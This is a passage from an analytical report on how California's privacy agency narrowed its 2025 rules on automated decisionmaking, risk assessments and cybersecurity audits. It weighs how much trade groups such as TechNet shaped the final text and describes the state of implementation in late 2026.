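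In passages CalChamber quoted from the meeting's transcript, Mactaggart said that automated decisionmaking "is just a tool" and "does not inherently impact privacy". He said the drafters had deliberately left it out of the provision on risk assessments, and warned that the rules would require an assessment from almost any business that used software. He also said stopping companies from advertising to their own customers had never been the intention. Another board member, Jeffrey Worthe, called the advertising provision a "pretty strange restriction" but did not vote against the package.

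Mactaggart returned to the subject in April 2025. According to a transcript quoted by TechFreedom, he said the agency was trying to regulate AI "through the back door of privacy" and that this would help people in Washington who wanted to override the California law altogether.

His account is useful evidence of what the drafters intended, but voters approved the text, and most of them would not have known about those private intentions. The provision on risk assessments does not mention ADMT, but this supports him only in part. The technology does not trigger an assessment by itself, yet the agency can still find that a particular use of it is risky. He has the stronger argument on advertising, where the text also supports him.

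The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote in June that many of the revised rules still exceeded the agency's authority, but TechFreedom considered its main concern resolved once the references to AI were removed. The board unanimously adopted the narrower final rules in July 2025, according to Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*.

### The Office's approval and the courts

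After the board adopted the rules, the Office of Administrative Law had 30 working days to check that they complied with California's Administrative Procedure Act, including its standard of authority. The legislators quoted Government Code section 11349(b), which defines authority as a provision of law that "permits or obligates the agency to adopt, amend, or repeal a regulation". By approving the rules in September 2025, the Office accepted that the agency had this authority.

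The Office's approval let the rules take effect, but it does not bind the courts. Under section 11350 of the same code, an interested person can ask a court to declare a regulation invalid. The court would then have to compare the regulation with the statute without considering the Office's approval.

No known lawsuit had challenged the final rules by early December 2026. The California Privacy Protection Agency's page lists the rulemaking as complete and mentions no litigation, but it would not necessarily mention a suit, and a case in a local court could have gone unnoticed. Businesses may have seen less reason to sue after the agency dropped the provisions that were hardest to defend. They may also be waiting, since the audit requirements only begin to phase in during 2027.

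In 2023, CalChamber sued the agency over an earlier set of rules. It asked the Sacramento Superior Court to order the agency to adopt complete regulations under Proposition 24 promptly, and to delay enforcement until businesses had had 12 months to prepare (CalChamber, 2023). The judge barred enforcement of each regulation for a year after it took effect. A state appeals court ruled for the agency in February 2024, and CalChamber (2024) reported that it was asking the California Supreme Court to review the decision. The case was about timing and did not settle the scope of the later rules. But when CalChamber sued, the agency had not yet adopted any rules on ADMT, risk assessments or audits, so in demanding complete regulations, CalChamber assumed that the agency had a duty to write them.

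A future challenge could raise constitutional claims, which a court could have to decide even if it rejected every argument about the agency's authority. CalChamber also argued that restrictions on advertising could violate the First Amendment, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the package unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce.

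## How the rules were narrowed, and what TechNet gained

Nearly all the narrowing happened between February and May 2025. The trade groups said the agency had changed little between the drafts its board began discussing in December 2023 and the November 2024 text. The May 2025 text was much narrower, and the agency adopted it that July without further substantive changes. Industry got most of what it wanted on ADMT and advertising, but only part of what it wanted on risk assessments and audits. TechNet shared in these gains, but there is no evidence that it won them on its own.

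### What changed

The table combines the May 2025 text and the final rules because they differ only in minor wording. An asterisk marks a request or objection from the joint letter, which TechNet signed. Unmarked ones come from CalChamber's separate brief.

| Subject | November 2024 text | May 2025 text and final rules | What industry wanted | Did it get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of ADMT | Technology that executes or replaces a human decision, or whose output is a key factor in one | Technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisionmaking | Only technology that decides without human control | Mostly |
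| Significant decisions | Finance, housing, insurance, education, employment, healthcare, criminal justice, essential goods and services | Finance, housing, education, employment, healthcare | Only high-risk uses* | In part |
| Behavioral advertising | Notice, opt-out, access and risk assessment, even for ads on a company's own site | No separate duties | No new category of "behavioral advertising"* | Yes |
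| Other profiling | Notice, opt-out, access and risk assessment | Risk assessment only, in fewer situations | No ADMT duties unless the technology makes a decision | In part |
| Training of systems | Notice, opt-out and risk assessment, depending on what the system could do | Risk assessment only, depending on what the business intends | No duties for training | In part |
| References to AI | A definition and several separate mentions | None | No new category of "artificial intelligence"* | Yes |
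| Risk assessments | Yearly filing of abridged versions; a ban on processing if the risks outweigh the benefits | Filing of basic facts; the statute's goal in place of the ban | Filing only when the agency asks | In part |
| Cybersecurity audits | A list of components, with an explanation for any that did not apply | Only the components the auditor considers applicable; first reports due from 2028 to 2030 | Audits based on recognized frameworks*; a full audit every three years | In part |
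| Pre-use notice | Yes | Yes, for significant decisions | No notice | No |

Under the shorter list of significant decisions, insurers can use software to refuse someone a policy without triggering the ADMT duties. Assigning work now counts as a significant decision only when the worker is an employee. That helps companies such as Uber, whose software assigns trips to contractors, but decisions about contractors' pay still count.

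The agency dropped the advertising opt-out that its critics had attacked most successfully. The CCPA's own opt-out still applies to advertising based on people's activity across different companies' sites.

The rules on profiling changed less obviously. A business must still do a risk assessment if it systematically observes workers, students or job applicants and uses automated processing to draw certain conclusions about them. For the public at large, the agency replaced "publicly accessible place" with a narrower term, "sensitive location". A shopping mall that tracks its visitors no longer needs an assessment for that reason alone, but a company that draws conclusions about people from their visits to a clinic or food pantry may need one. In June, some commenters objected that the agency had no power to create this category either.

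Deleting the references to AI had little effect on the ADMT rules but had more effect on the rules for training models. Businesses no longer need a risk assessment just because they use personal information to train a generative model or a system that could produce deepfakes.

Risk assessments became easier to prepare and much less visible to the agency. Businesses no longer have to estimate their expected profit, and they can reuse an assessment written for another state's law if it meets California's requirements. They file only a count of their assessments, the categories of personal information involved, and a statement under penalty of perjury that they did the work. This largely addresses the trade groups' doubt that staff could read so many filings, but the agency can't judge the quality of an assessment without requesting it. A business then has 30 days to provide the full report,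 up from 10 business days.

The CPPA gave industry only part of what it asked for on cybersecurity audits. Commenters wanted businesses that use an established security framework to count as compliant. The agency refused, explaining in its Final Statement of Reasons that using a framework is not necessarily the same as having the thorough and independent audit that the CCPA requires. But a business can reuse an audit based on the federal government's Cybersecurity Framework if that audit meets all the other requirements. An executive responsible for the audits, rather than a board member, now signs the yearly certification.

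Businesses also got more time. According to the National Law Review, those with more than $100 million in revenue must finish their first audit reports by April 1, 2028. Those with $50 million to $100 million have until April 2029, and smaller ones until April 2030.

In one change that went against business, the agency removed the exception that had let a company refuse an opt-out if it was using ADMT for security or to prevent fraud. The loss is probably small, because few security tools make significant decisions by themselves.

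### The recruiter's ranking under the final rules

The new definition of ADMT depends on what the person using the software does. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes it as technology that uses computation "to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A business substantially replaces human decisionmaking when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

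- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyze the output and any other relevant information; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

In the earlier example of a company that has software rank 300 job applications, suppose the recruiter understands the scores, reads every application and is free to hire anyone. Under the November 2024 text, the software was ADMT if the ranking was a key factor in the choice. Under the final rules it is not ADMT, even if the ranking strongly influences the recruiter, so the company does not have to give applicants a pre-use notice, an opt-out or an explanation.

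If the software instead rejects everyone below a certain score and nobody checks the rejections, it is ADMT. The company then has all three duties, although it doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it meets the exception for human appeals or the one for hiring tools.

Many employers will fall between these cases. Suppose the recruiter opens only the top 20 of 300 applications. A person has clearly decided among those 20, but the other 280 applicants were rejected on their scores alone. The natural reading is that the software replaced human judgment for those 280. The company could reply that there was only one decision, whom to hire, and that the recruiter made it.

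The CPPA's answers to the June 2025 comments favor job applicants. For example, it refused a request to exempt "search term software", which recruiters use to narrow a pool of candidates. It wrote that the ADMT rules would apply if a business used such software to make a significant decision without human involvement. This leaves open whether narrowing the pool is itself a significant decision.

### Can employers classify their way out?

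The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group in Washington, published a coalition letter dated June 2, 2025 (EPIC, 2025). The coalition called the new definitions too narrow to mean anything for many Californians. It was most concerned about workers, and warned that an employer could "self-certify itself out of coverage" by deciding that its software did not fall under the definition. Consumer Reports also objected to the cuts.

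Other commenters supported this concern by pointing to New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated tools in employment decisions and which they said businesses had avoided by the same method. Others cited automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too readily. A recruiter can meet every formal condition and still approve whatever the software suggests. These commenters wanted the rules to require that reviewers have enough time and resources as well as authority.

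The CPPA answered that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage" if it is using ADMT as the rules define it, because that would violate the CCPA. It declined to add the words about time and resources, saying that analyzing the output already includes spending the time needed. On that view, a recruiter who clicked through 300 applications in 20 minutes would probably not count as involved. The agency also said that existing laws against discrimination still apply.

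This answers the legal objection better than the practical one. An employer that wrongly decides its software is not ADMT breaks the law, but because it sends no notice, applicants may never learn that it used software they could complain about. It might not do a risk assessment either. The agency would have to find the violation through an investigation or from someone inside the company. The earlier definition also had gray areas, but an employer could not escape it just by having a person review the results.

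### From the April meeting to adoption

The turning point was the board's meeting on April 4, 2025, when it directed the staff to narrow the ADMT rules. The National Law Review reported that Governor Gavin Newsom later wrote to the agency that he was "pleased to learn about the Board's decision". His letter came after the decision, so it cannot have caused it, but it may have encouraged the board to follow through.

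On May 1 the board voted to modify the proposed rules, and on May 9 the agency opened the new text to comment. The vote was unanimous, according to the agency's announcement, carried in Mondaq's *California Privacy Protection Agency Opens Formal Comment Period on Revised Proposed Regulations* (2025). Six months earlier, the board had voted 4–1 to begin the formal rulemaking.

The agency projected that the revisions would save businesses about $2.25 billion in the first year, or 64% of the previous cost. It put the saving on the ADMT rules at 83%. The agency's chair, Jennifer Urban, described the result as "cut to the bone". The $2.25 billion and 64% figures imply that the $3.5 billion estimate the trade groups had attacked was for the first year alone.

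By these figures, the cuts to ADMT accounted for less than half of the savings. If the remaining $143 million that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited is 17% of the old ADMT cost, the old cost was about $840 million and the cuts saved about $700 million. Less publicized changes in the rest of the package saved businesses the other $1.5 billion or so, about twice as much.

The agency changed almost nothing in response to the comments that arrived by June 2. It added wording to clarify that profiling is ADMT only when it replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking. Several commenters had asked for this, but the agency thought the rules were already clear and classed the edit as non-substantial. It did not make the further cuts businesses wanted or restore the earlier protections consumer groups wanted back.

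Any letter TechNet sent in June 2025 therefore had no substantive effect on the text. At most, industry support may have helped the agency resist calls to restore what it had cut. If TechNet influenced the substance of the rules, it did so before May 9. The board adopted the rules unanimously on July 24, and the Office of Administrative Law approved them on September 22.

### How much credit TechNet can claim

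The best evidence for TechNet's influence is that some of the changes closely match the joint letter. The agency deleted the definitions of "behavioral advertising" and "artificial intelligence", both of which the signers had challenged. It also limited ADMT to what it called a "higher-risk use", after the signers had objected to rules on ADMT that was "not high-risk".

The changes match the signers' criticisms most closely on audits. The CPPA dropped a requirement to explain why a component did not apply and how other safeguards made up for it. The signers had criticized this requirement, and the CPPA attributed the change to public comments that had raised the same concern.

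But the agency did not name the commenters who persuaded it, and TechNet was one of many critics of the rules. Eighteen other associations signed the joint letter, and CalChamber separately made the same points in far more detail. Eighteen legislators had objected to the regulation of AI, and Alastair Mactaggart, a member of the agency's board, had attacked the advertising provision.

The agency's stated reasons give little indication of how much each of these influences mattered. It said it had narrowed the definition of ADMT in response to comments asking for closer alignment with other jurisdictions. For the changes on AI and advertising, it cited a wish to simplify the rules "at this time", and it denied that the original version had gone too far. Those reasons may be incomplete, since an agency that expects lawsuits has little reason to admit that it might have exceeded its authority.

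In February 2025 the trade groups themselves wrote that a year of raising these concerns had achieved almost nothing, which also makes it harder to credit them with the board's change of course six weeks later. By then the agency had a formal record of objections to answer. Organized business opposition probably mattered a good deal, but the outcome would probably have been much the same without TechNet's signature.

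The gains may also be temporary. The CPPA wrote that it may revisit the definitions of both ADMT and significant decisions in future rules.

### Where things stood in late 2026

Most of the package took effect on January 1, 2026, but the ADMT duties do not apply until January 1, 2027. As of early December 2026, no business had been required to give a pre-use notice or honor an opt-out under those duties, and nobody knew how strictly the agency would test claims of human involvement. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to complete risk assessments for processing that was already under way, and the first filings are due in April 2028.

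In April 2026 the agency invited comments on privacy notices and employee data. In its May 20 reply, included in a collection published by the CPPA (2026), TechNet urged the agency "to refrain from initiating new rulemakings on these topics at this time". TechNet argued that companies were still working out how to comply with the rules on ADMT, risk assessments and audits, and needed time to do so before facing new ones.

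This is a reasonable argument for a delay, but it could justify a long one. The smallest businesses that need audits have until 2030 to finish their first reports, so waiting for everyone to adjust could put off new rules for years. Industry had asked for gentler requirements and received a long phase-in, which TechNet could now cite as a reason for the agency to wait.

In the letter, TechNet asked the agency, if it went ahead, to give companies flexibility in how they deliver notices, especially on devices with small screens or none. It also asked the agency to exempt sensitive employee records, such as those from internal investigations, and not to require audits of service providers. TechNet argued that privacy policies had become so long that people click through them without understanding their choices, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that existing notices adequately inform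 people of their rights.

CalChamber's letter of the same day opened with the same request. Both groups wrote, in nearly identical words, that a "measured" approach would serve businesses and consumers better than continuous expansion. This close coordination is another reason it is difficult to isolate TechNet's influence on the earlier rules.

The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, asked the agency to change the rules it had just finished. It wanted the agency to clarify that assigning routine workflow tickets is not a significant decision, and to exempt more everyday uses of employee data from risk assessments.

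Bloomberg Law reported in June that the agency had not decided whether to proceed. That summer, CalPrivacy's page on the subject, *Employee data*, still described the work as gathering information about whether any change was necessary.
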